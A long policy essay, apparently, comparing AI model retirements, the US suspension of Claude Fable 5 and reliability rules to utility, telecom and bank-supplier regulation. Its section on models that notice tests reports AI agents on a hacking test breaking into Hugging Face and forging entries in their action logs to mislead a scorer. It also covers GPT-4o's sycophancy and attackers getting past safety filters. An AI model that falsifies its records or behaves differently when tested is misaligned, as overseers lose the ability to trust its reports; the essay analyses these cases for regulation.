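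On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that GPT-5, which left on the same day, got three months' notice. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o until April 3 in their custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. OpenAI made no change to the API at that time.

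OpenAI's main reason for withdrawing GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because free users could not select it. If 5% of users paid, a share assumed here for illustration, then 2% of paying users chose GPT-4o each day. Even with only 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. Still, few companies keep a service running for 2% of its customers unless a law requires it.

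### Permission to retire a model

Two American laws restrict when a company can stop providing a service. Section 214 of the Communications Act prohibits a carrier from ending service to a community without the FCC's approval. Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act is stricter in some ways. An interstate gas company can't abandon a pipeline or a service until federal regulators have held a hearing and found either that the gas supply is running out or that the public convenience or necessity permits the company to stop. This duty can continue even after the company's contract with the buyer has expired.

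A rule like this would protect an API customer whose provider let a contract lapse. It is less certain that the rule would cover GPT-4o. OpenAI could argue that its service is ChatGPT, and that replacing the model behind it is a change of equipment, which usually needs no approval. Users who chose GPT-4o by name and paid for it would reasonably answer that they were buying that model.

#### Notice

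The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) made it easier to withdraw old telephone services by simplifying the rules for companies that want to shut down copper lines. A company must tell its customers no later than the day it applies, customers can object, and approval is automatic on the 31st day unless the FCC intervenes. As of April 2026, the main discontinuance rules had not taken effect and had no start date (Federal Register, 2026).

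Under that timetable, OpenAI could not have removed GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5. People who protested after the removal could have objected during the month before it, when OpenAI would have had time to respond. The final retirement would have changed much less, since an application filed on January 29 would have taken effect on March 1, 16 days after the actual date.

#### An adequate substitute

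A regulator also has to decide whether customers have an alternative. The FCC's experience suggests that the test for this should not be too elaborate. In 2016 it adopted a detailed test that included measurements of the replacement's performance. AT&T filed the first application under it nearly eight years later and spent several months on the testing. The 2026 order instead lists five kinds of acceptable replacement, such as internet-based calling over a company's own facilities, and allows a carrier to rely on services that other companies offer.

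If a regulator treated AI models the same way, GPT-5.2 and the leading models from Anthropic and Google would easily qualify as substitutes for GPT-4o in most uses. OpenAI had also responded to complaints about losing GPT-4o by adding settings that let users make its newer models friendlier or more enthusiastic.

But a substitute that is adequate on average can still fail some customers. Makers of alarm systems told the FCC that five million installed alarm panels still used signals designed for old telephone lines, and asked it to require that replacement services carry those signals reliably. The FCC refused, partly because it had given the industry almost a decade's warning. A software firm that has tuned its instructions to GPT-4o is in a similar position, but it doesn't have ten years to prepare. Time to test a replacement is more useful to such a firm than a regulator's finding that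 the replacement is adequate. Telecompetitor's *FCC reaches deregulation compromise to hasten IP transition* quotes FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez as warning that withdrawal has the most severe effects in places "where alternatives are least mature". The AI equivalent might be a language that the new model handles worse than the old one.

#### Cost

Old systems can be expensive to keep. The FCC's *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) cites a company that reported spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. An old AI model costs far less to keep, but the problem is similar. Its parameters have to stay in the memory of specialized chips, so even with few users it can tie up servers that the provider could use for a popular model. The provider also has to keep updating the old model's filters as people find new ways around them.

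One compromise is what telephone regulators call grandfathering, in which a company keeps an old service for existing customers but doesn't sell it to new ones (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Adopts Copper Retirement, Call Center Onshoring Orders*, 2026). The number of users then falls by itself. The FCC's order lets carriers do this for many copper services without applying first. Grandfathering a model would suit businesses with working products built on it, particularly if the provider could charge them the cost of the servers they still need.

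#### Known flaws

Grandfathering suits GPT-4o's most devoted users less well, because a model, unlike an old copper phone line, can encourage its users' bad ideas. Some of these users liked GPT-4o because it was so agreeable, and OpenAI had warned that sycophancy could lead people to rely on a model emotionally. The April rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy, but the restored version was still known for pleasing people. A duty to keep serving existing users would have preserved this flaw for the people it was most likely to affect.

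A provider should therefore be able to retire a model more quickly if it can show that the model has a serious flaw and that a safer replacement exists. Section 214 already lets the FCC authorize an emergency stoppage, but a provider whose model poses an immediate danger should be able to withdraw it first and justify the decision afterward. In the case of Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the withdrawal. For a milder flaw like GPT-4o's, a few months' notice seems fairer than 15 days or a duty to continue indefinitely, because it would give attached users time to adjust without leaving the flawed model in use for years.

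#### What providers promise now

Providers' own commitments give customers some warning but few rights. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* promises notice before the company retires models from the API, but doesn't say how much. Large business and education customers can switch on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. In 2025, Anthropic was promising at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. These periods are short by the standards of telephone service, but models are also available for only a short time. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after releasing it, so a 120-day notice period would have had to begin almost as soon as the model came out.

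A minimum of 60 or 90 days for API customers would therefore be a reasonable rule, with an exception for dangerous models. Providers could also store a retired model's parameters, which is much cheaper than running it. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to do this for its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storage alone doesn't help a customer whose product has stopped working, but it makes a mistaken retirement reversible. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within a day in August 2025 only because it still had the model.

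## The government-ordered suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 became unavailable within hours on June 12, 2026, three days after its launch, because the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it. The model returned on July 1 with a stricter filter. By contrast, OpenAI chose to retire GPT-4o and gave users 15 days' notice. Utility law also allows emergency orders, but officials use them mostly to keep a service running.

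### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness that day on a White House call about something else, and then told the Treasury Secretary.

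The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat.

The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a license to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

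On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, which Anthropic described as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

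### Is using a model an export?

Export controls cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company immediately, without public comment, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

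Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for the order, which also covered Canadians and Britons.

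A larger difficulty is that Fable 5's customers receive only its answers, while the model's parameters stay on the provider's servers. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

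Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so access to a model is nearly as good as possession. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rebuts this by pointing out that the deemed-export rule already exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it.

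*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the government's authority plausible. It suggests that some of a model's answers, such as information needed to build cyberattack tools, could themselves be controlled technology. But that theory supports a limit on particular answers better than a ban on all foreign use, and the letter named the models themselves. The order's legal basis was probably weak, though no court ruled on it before Lutnick withdrew the order.

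### How Fable 5 changed

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported weakness in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that good, its opinion would have been useful before the order. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, was asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis. S&P Global (2026) reports that he cited CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the center was only peripherally involved in the decision.

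Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured how the new classifier's extra false positives affected Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks. The score fell by roughly 10 points, to 54.8%. Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 lost about half of its lead over the older model.

Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that required diagnosing a fault from a running system's records. Scores on those tasks fell from about 70% to 50%, while scores on integration tasks fell by only two points. A separate test of professional work outside software showed no real change. The pattern makes sense because looking for the cause of a crash resembles looking for a flaw to attack. The water company's engineer, investigating why a pump controller had stopped, would have been more likely to get an answer from Opus 4.8 in July than in June.

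Emergency orders to power companies usually increase the supply of electricity, but this order led to a model that refused more requests. Anthropic had good reason to err toward refusing, because officials had shown that they might withdraw a model over one weakness in its filter but had threatened no penalty for blocking harmless debugging.

### What customers lost

The losses seem to have been modest, mainly because Fable 5 was so new. Forrester's *Total Recall* considers substantial harm to large companies unlikely, since most had not yet built the model into their products. But some may have lost service without choosing Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that some business software switches to the latest model automatically.

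Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 after its Canadian developers lost access. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)) and argued that it could never catch up in such a fast-moving business. "Existential" is a strong word for losing a model that had been out for three days, while Opus 4.8 was still available. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

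The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. British hospitals had been piloting one of them, according to a post by the MP Alistair Carns quoted in CXM (2026). The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it may have done the most harm to organizations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. Those organizations lost access for at least two weeks.

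The same order against a year-old model would do far more damage, because thousands of products might depend on it by then.

### Emergency orders in utility law

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity during a war or an emergency such as a power shortage. Officials use it mainly to maintain the power supply, as in May 2025, when the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running past its planned closing date.

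Section 706 of the Communications Act is closer to the June order because it allows shutdowns. A president who has proclaimed a war or a threat of war may close any facility for wire communication, or take it over and compensate the owner. A proclaimed national emergency is enough to do the same to radio stations.

| | Section 202(c), electricity | Section 706, wire communication | June 12 order |
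|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | The Secretary must find that an emergency exists | The president must proclaim war or a threat of war | Cited two laws but gave no facts |
| Advance notice | Not required | Not required | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account |
| Time limit | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law | Six months after the war or threat ends | None |
| Review | A rehearing, then a federal appeals court | No special procedure, except a lawsuit over compensation for a takeover | No special procedure; Anthropic could apply for a license |
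| Priority users | None named in the section | The president may put defense messages first in wartime | None until June 26 |

Utility law does not guarantee more notice than Commerce gave. The Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy act "with or without notice", which is sensible when a grid might fail within the hour. Utility law differs mainly in what happens after the order.

#### Grounds and review

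A company that gets an order under section 202(c) knows which emergency the Secretary has found and can dispute that the emergency exists. Lutnick's letter "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so Anthropic had to guess at the evidence from conversations with officials and a report that it believed had prompted the order.

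On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing information. Their questions, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), included what the factual basis for the order was, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what it would have to do to restore access, and who would decide. An ordinary utility order would have stated at least its factual basis.

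Customers also have less protection in court. Congress exempted export controls from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A customer like Legion therefore has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and can't simply argue that the decision was unreasonable. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although they review license applications.

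#### Time limits

Under another part of the Federal Power Act, which deals with attacks on the grid, an emergency order expires after 15 days unless the president states in writing that the emergency continues or the measure is still needed. Under that rule, the June 12 order would have lapsed on June 27, three days before Lutnick withdrew it.

A time limit does not guarantee restraint, because officials can renew an order, as the Energy Department did with its order to the Campbell plant in August and again in November 2025. But they have to defend the order again each time, and opponents get a new decision to challenge. Lutnick's order would have continued "until further notice" even if officials had lost interest in it.

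#### Hospitals and other priority users

The Telecommunications Service Priority program, which the FCC created in 1988, lets hospitals, police departments and emergency call centers enroll their telephone lines for priority repair. After a storm or an attack, the telephone company must restore those lines before ordinary ones.

Lutnick's letter of June 26 did something similar by letting operators of critical infrastructure regain access to Mythos 5 first. But the government settled the list of operators only after two weeks of suspension, and the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. The letter did not help a hospital that had been using Fable 5 to summarize patients' records, though the hospital's requests had little to do with hacking. If the hospital had enrolled beforehand, officials could have exempted it on the first evening of the suspension.

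### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The government's case started from Anthropic's own repeated warnings that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release without safeguards. Only filters separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a serious flaw in them could have given dangerous skills to anyone with an account. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that a government eventually believes a company that describes its product "as a munition" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

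Officials also thought that Anthropic had responded badly. According to Rozenshtein, White House adviser David Sacks said that the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order. Trust was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organizations that were not on a list the administration had approved, and that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

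Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and gave no access to Mythos 5's distinctive abilities. It later found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from a Chinese company, could produce the same results. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report.

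Anthropic claimed more broadly that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That is true if the standard is a filter that nobody can get around. Anthropic suspects that no provider can build one today, and Reddie (2026) agrees in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that perfect protection is unattainable for now.

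But the government doesn't seem to have applied that standard. An official told Axios that the concern was limited to models at Mythos's level or above, and Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic fixed one weakness and made some promises. Anthropic's claim therefore overstates what happened. It is fairer as a criticism of the letter, which set no standard and left every other developer to guess. The exemption for weaker models also matters less as competitors catch up. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first.

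On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better argument about the reported weakness, because removing Fable 5 denied an attacker very little if weaker models gave the same results. The government's argument was stronger for weaknesses that nobody had found yet. Few determined users had tested the filters three days after launch, and a company that dismissed one report might be slow to act on a worse one.

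That uncertainty could justify a short pause, or a narrower order to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic could already do. It does not explain a rule based on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British security researcher could not.

### Powers to halt a model

Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to stop unsafe releases, but it wants a statute to set a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The existing American process is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2 tells agencies to set up a framework in which developers can show officials a new model up to 30 days before release. The process sounds less voluntary in light of Kessler's statement to the House committee that companies know his bureau has "tools at our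 disposal" if they don't follow that path.

Congress has been considering a firmer measure. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had not published any text and were still discussing how strong the blocking power should be. A power to block releases might not cover a model like Fable 5, which was already in use when the government ordered its suspension.

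Under Anthropic's own bill, which Politico published in October, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would have had trouble showing such a risk with the evidence made public in June. The model would stay available until the government won, whereas the Senate approach could keep it off the market while its developer sued. Safety advocates called the bill too weak, and their concern about speed is reasonable because an attacker may need only a few days. A judge's power to issue a temporary order before a full hearing would address much of that concern.

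Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Acting this early would avoid disrupting customers, because nobody depends on a model that doesn't exist yet, but officials would have to judge the model's dangers before they could test it.

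Since August the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also gives providers procedural rights taken from European product-safety law. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

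If a regulator had followed the ordinary European timetable from June 12, Anthropic would have had until June 26 to respond, with Fable 5 still online. The urgent procedure would have allowed an immediate shutdown but required written reasons and a prompt review, which is close to what the House members were asking for.

These European rights belong to the provider, and a hospital that relied on a recalled model would have no similar right to be heard. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the telephone system's priority list. A recall law could fill that gap by requiring the provider to keep a safer model available to enrolled customers, with enough capacity for all of them to switch on the same night.

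## Reliability rules for electric grids and for banks' suppliers

Reliability rules are meant to prevent failures, whereas an order like the one against Fable 5 comes after officials believe they have found a danger. North American power companies have had to follow binding rules since 2007, and European and British regulators now have related powers over the technology companies that banks depend on.

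### How grid standards became binding

On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. The local power company's operators reacted slowly, partly because they didn't know their alarm software had failed. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found that the Ohio company had violated several industry standards, including one on how quickly operators must return an overloaded system to a safe state. But the standards were voluntary, and the task force's first recommendation was to make them binding.

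In 2005, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under it, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, drafts reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, as it did when it gave NERC 18 months to address risks from the grid's equipment suppliers.

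FERC set the maximum fine at $1,584,648 per violation per day in its 2025 inflation adjustment. Actual fines are usually much lower. In 2019 one power company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 cybersecurity violations, or about $79,000 each.

A similar arrangement for AI would make some sense because the people who know most about how models fail mostly work for the companies that make them. However, NERC has to satisfy hundreds of companies with different interests, whereas an AI version might have three or four important members. They could easily agree on standards that suited them and that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

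NERC's process is also slow. In July 2024 it submitted 11 revised cybersecurity standards, which FERC approved in March 2026. They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-4o shortly before NERC submitted the standards and retired it from ordinary ChatGPT accounts a month before FERC approved them. An AI standard that named particular filters or training methods would probably be out of date by the time it applied, so it would have to state a goal and let providers choose how to meet it. NERC's revisions took roughly this approach to let power companies adopt newer technology.

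### Patches and changes

Two of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards deal with problems that AI providers also have. One covers fixing known flaws, and the other covers making sure that a change doesn't break something else.

#### The 35-day patch cycle

NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires a power company to check for new security patches at least every 35 days for computer systems whose failure could do medium or high damage to the grid. Within 35 days of finishing the check, the company must install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for dealing with the flaw in another way. The company can therefore take about 70 days to install a patch released the day after a check. A plan can allow more time, and a senior manager at the company can extend the plan's deadline.

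An article in Energy Central criticizes the rule for ignoring how dangerous each flaw is. A company has to spend time on a patch that fixes almost nothing, even when a more serious problem needs attention.

This criticism would be even stronger for AI models. Anthropic fixed the reported weakness in Fable 5 in less than three weeks, within a 35-day limit, but the government was unwilling to leave the model online for one more night. By contrast, a fix for a trick that gets a model to swear can wait for the next release. A rule for models should set deadlines by severity, perhaps one day for a weakness that gives people serious help with a weapon and 35 days for most others.

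The deadline would also need to start from a different point. A power company usually waits for a software supplier to publish a patch, but an AI provider has to make its own. If the deadline ran from the patch's release, a provider could avoid it by never finishing the patch, so the deadline should run from the first credible report of the weakness. The option of writing a plan is worth keeping, because a provider that can't repair a filter quickly could send the affected requests to a weaker model in the meantime.

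#### Change control

The current version of CIP-010 requires companies to keep a record of the approved software, patches and network openings on each important system, and to authorize any departure from it. The 2028 version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, focuses on effects by requiring companies to authorize any change that would "alter the behavior" of a cybersecurity control, such as a firewall or a virus scanner. They must then verify that the control still works. For the most important systems, they must test the change before making it, in a setting as close as possible to the real one, and record any differences between the two settings. They must also check those systems for unauthorized changes at least every 35 days.

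The power company authorizes its own changes without a regulator's advance approval, so the rule is much quicker to comply with than the notice periods for telephone tariffs. The company keeps the evidence for three years so that auditors can check it.

A safety classifier closely resembles the controls in CIP-010-5, because a small change can alter what it blocks. The rule also fits OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o in April 2025, when none of the company's required tests measured flattery. A duty to check every existing safeguard after a change would have required a flattery test if OpenAI had listed its rule against flattery as a safeguard. CIP-010-5 lets each company define which changes count, and an AI provider with the same freedom could leave out whatever it found hard to measure, so a regulator should set a minimum list.

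#### When a system can't comply

NERC also proposed to excuse a power company from some requirements if its equipment can't meet them. NERC's example was a "black box" device with few adjustable settings. The company would document the limitation and choose an equally effective alternative. In its Federal Register order, FERC approved the wording but objected that companies could grant themselves exceptions without telling anyone. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make companies report each use of the exception, and give FERC an annual summary.

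AI providers would constantly want this exception, since nobody can yet make a model refuse every dangerous request. FERC's solution seems about right for them too. A provider could admit that it can't guarantee a behavior but would have to report the gap and add another protection, such as closer monitoring or fewer permissions for the model.

### Uptime and reliable behavior

Customers of online services often measure reliability by uptime, the share of time a service is working. A service with 99.9% uptime may be down for 8.76 hours a year. Uptime is easy to measure and matters to a business that has built a product on a model, but a model can be online all year and still give bad answers.

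An AI service can have perfect uptime and still refuse a customer's requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its own computers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, so the providers' filters blocked them. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

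#### What a behavioral standard needs

GPT-4o's flattery suggested making providers file a test and a maximum failure rate for each important principle. This requires several decisions, including what counts as a failure. Suppose the software firm behind the water company's maintenance assistant now lets it adjust pumps itself. Defining failure as turning off a pump's safety shutoff without an engineer's approval would be better than forbidding the assistant to act unsafely, which would be too vague.

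The firm then needs a test, such as a large set of simulated pump faults, some of which make disabling the shutoff look tempting. It should test the assistant with the same instructions, tools and filters that customers get, since these can greatly affect its behavior. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model's tendency to break into computer systems during one hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. A regulator would probably want results both with and without these protections, because an attacker might find a way around them.

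A standard might set the threshold at one failure per million requests. A model that fails at that rate has a (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests in a row, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 million. A provider would therefore need about 3 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million. This would cost $30,000 at a cent per test, or $3 million at a dollar per test, which is a plausible price for long tasks.

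The provider would have to repeat the test after each update, because the old result applies to a model that customers no longer use. That could discourage small safety updates if each one cost $3 million to test. A sensible compromise would be to require a short test before an urgent fix and the full test within a few weeks after it.

Even a very low failure rate produces many failures when a model is widely used. At one failure per million requests, 1.2 billion requests produce 1,200 failures. Hardly anyone would want a regulator to intervene over 1,200 rude remarks, but 1,200 disabled safety shutoffs on pumps would be far too many. In that case, the firm should fit each pump with a separate device that blocks any command to disable the shutoff, whatever the model does. The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on the harm per failure and the number of requests, so a rate that is fine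 for a small startup may be unacceptable for ChatGPT.

### Why misuse is harder to measure

Engineers can estimate how often a transformer will fail because they have records for thousands of similar transformers, and because bad weather is no more likely to hit the weakest one than any other. Grid planners use such records to decide how much spare capacity to keep.

An attacker looks for the weakest point. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the ways to phrase a dangerous request. Someone who tries 300 unrelated wordings still has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. That person can then reuse the wording or post it online, and the filter's failure rate for everyone who has seen it may be close to 100% until the provider fixes the filter. So the 1% failure rate, though accurate for random wordings, is a poor guide to how much harm the filter would prevent.

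NERC's cybersecurity standards require power companies to take specific measures, such as installing patches, keeping logs and limiting access. They don't set an acceptable rate of successful attacks. AI regulators could similarly require specific safeguards against misuse and use failure rates mainly for accidental errors. They could also measure effort, for example by recording how many hours skilled testers need to get past a filter. This measure is imperfect because the next tester may be more skilled or have a better model to help.

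#### Models that notice the test

Compliance tests also assume that whatever is being tested behaves as it would in ordinary use. Volkswagen violated this assumption by selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the provider intending it.

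The July intrusion into Hugging Face provides some evidence. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools, caused it while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They thought hard about how an automated scorer would grade them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found that the agents studied ways to forge or delete records of their actions. In roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had successfully faked some entries, so that one command appeared in place of another. The faking was small in scale, and the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way.

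A regulator's test would be another scorer, so a provider might submit such records as evidence of good behavior without realizing they were false. The obvious remedy is to keep records where the model can't reach them. CIP-007 requires power companies to keep security logs for at least 90 days where possible and, for the most important systems, to review a sample every 15 days. A similar review of a model's real conversations would be harder for the model to recognize as a test, but it would intrude on customers' privacy and tend to miss rare failures. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including a failure that happens once in a million conversations. Reviewers would therefore need automated monitors to pick out suspicious cases.

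### Technology suppliers to banks

Financial regulators handle reliability differently, by supervising banks and, more recently, some of the banks' suppliers.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required every bank and insurer it covers to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Three European authorities use the registers to find suppliers whose failure would affect much of the financial system, especially where customers would struggle to replace them. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these "critical" suppliers in November 2025. The list has 19 companies, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. It includes large cloud and software companies but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI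 or Anthropic.

In Britain, the Treasury designates suppliers for oversight by the Bank of England and two financial regulators. The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Lewis Silkin expects more designations in *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), so an AI developer could be added later.

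Some models may already be covered indirectly. Amazon's cloud business sells access to Claude, Microsoft's sells OpenAI's models, and Google's sells its own. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore has a designated supplier, but one that buys it directly from Anthropic does not. Even Amazon's Claude service might fall outside the British rules, because according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) they cover only the systemic services that a designated company provides to the financial sector.

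The lists also miss companies further down the supply chain. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wasn't on the European authorities' list. On the day they published it, a Cloudflare outage made many websites unavailable, including ChatGPT. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) suggests that regulators might reach such companies by examining how designated suppliers manage their subcontractors. A bank may also depend indirectly on an AI developer if the bank's accounting software sends requests to a model the bank has never heard of.

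#### Reports, tests and exit plans

Most of DORA's duties fall on the banks, whether or not their supplier is on the list. A bank must notify its regulator of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one about a month later. Banks must also test important systems every year, and the larger ones must hire people to attack their systems at least every three years. Banks also need an exit plan for any supplier that supports an important function.

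European overseers can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect its offices and recommend changes. As a last resort, regulators can make banks stop using a supplier that ignores the recommendations. The British rules put more duties directly on the supplier. It must test how its services would cope with severe but plausible disruptions, report serious incidents to regulators and customers, and plan for what happens if it stops providing a service.

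These duties would help with an outage or a sudden cutoff like Windsurf's. An exit plan would have to go further for a model than for data storage, because moving a bank's files doesn't change them, but a replacement model may approve different loans. Under a useful plan, the bank would run a few thousand past cases through the replacement model and compare the results before it needed to switch.

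The duties would do less about a model that stays online but gives wrong answers. Under DORA, an event counts as an incident only if it compromises the security of a bank's computer systems. If a model misjudges loan applications because its developer trained it badly, no system has been hacked or has crashed. The bank might have to report the losses under other financial rules, but the technology regulators might not learn of the problem.

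### The same error at many banks

Banks often make mistakes, but the financial system can usually absorb them because different banks make different ones. Shared AI models could lead many banks to make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 banks each use a model to interpret economic news, and each day a model has a 1% chance of badly misreading an announcement. If the banks' errors are unrelated, about one bank a day gets it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 banks use the same model and ask it much the same question, they will all get it wrong together about once every 100 days, and usually none will on the other days.

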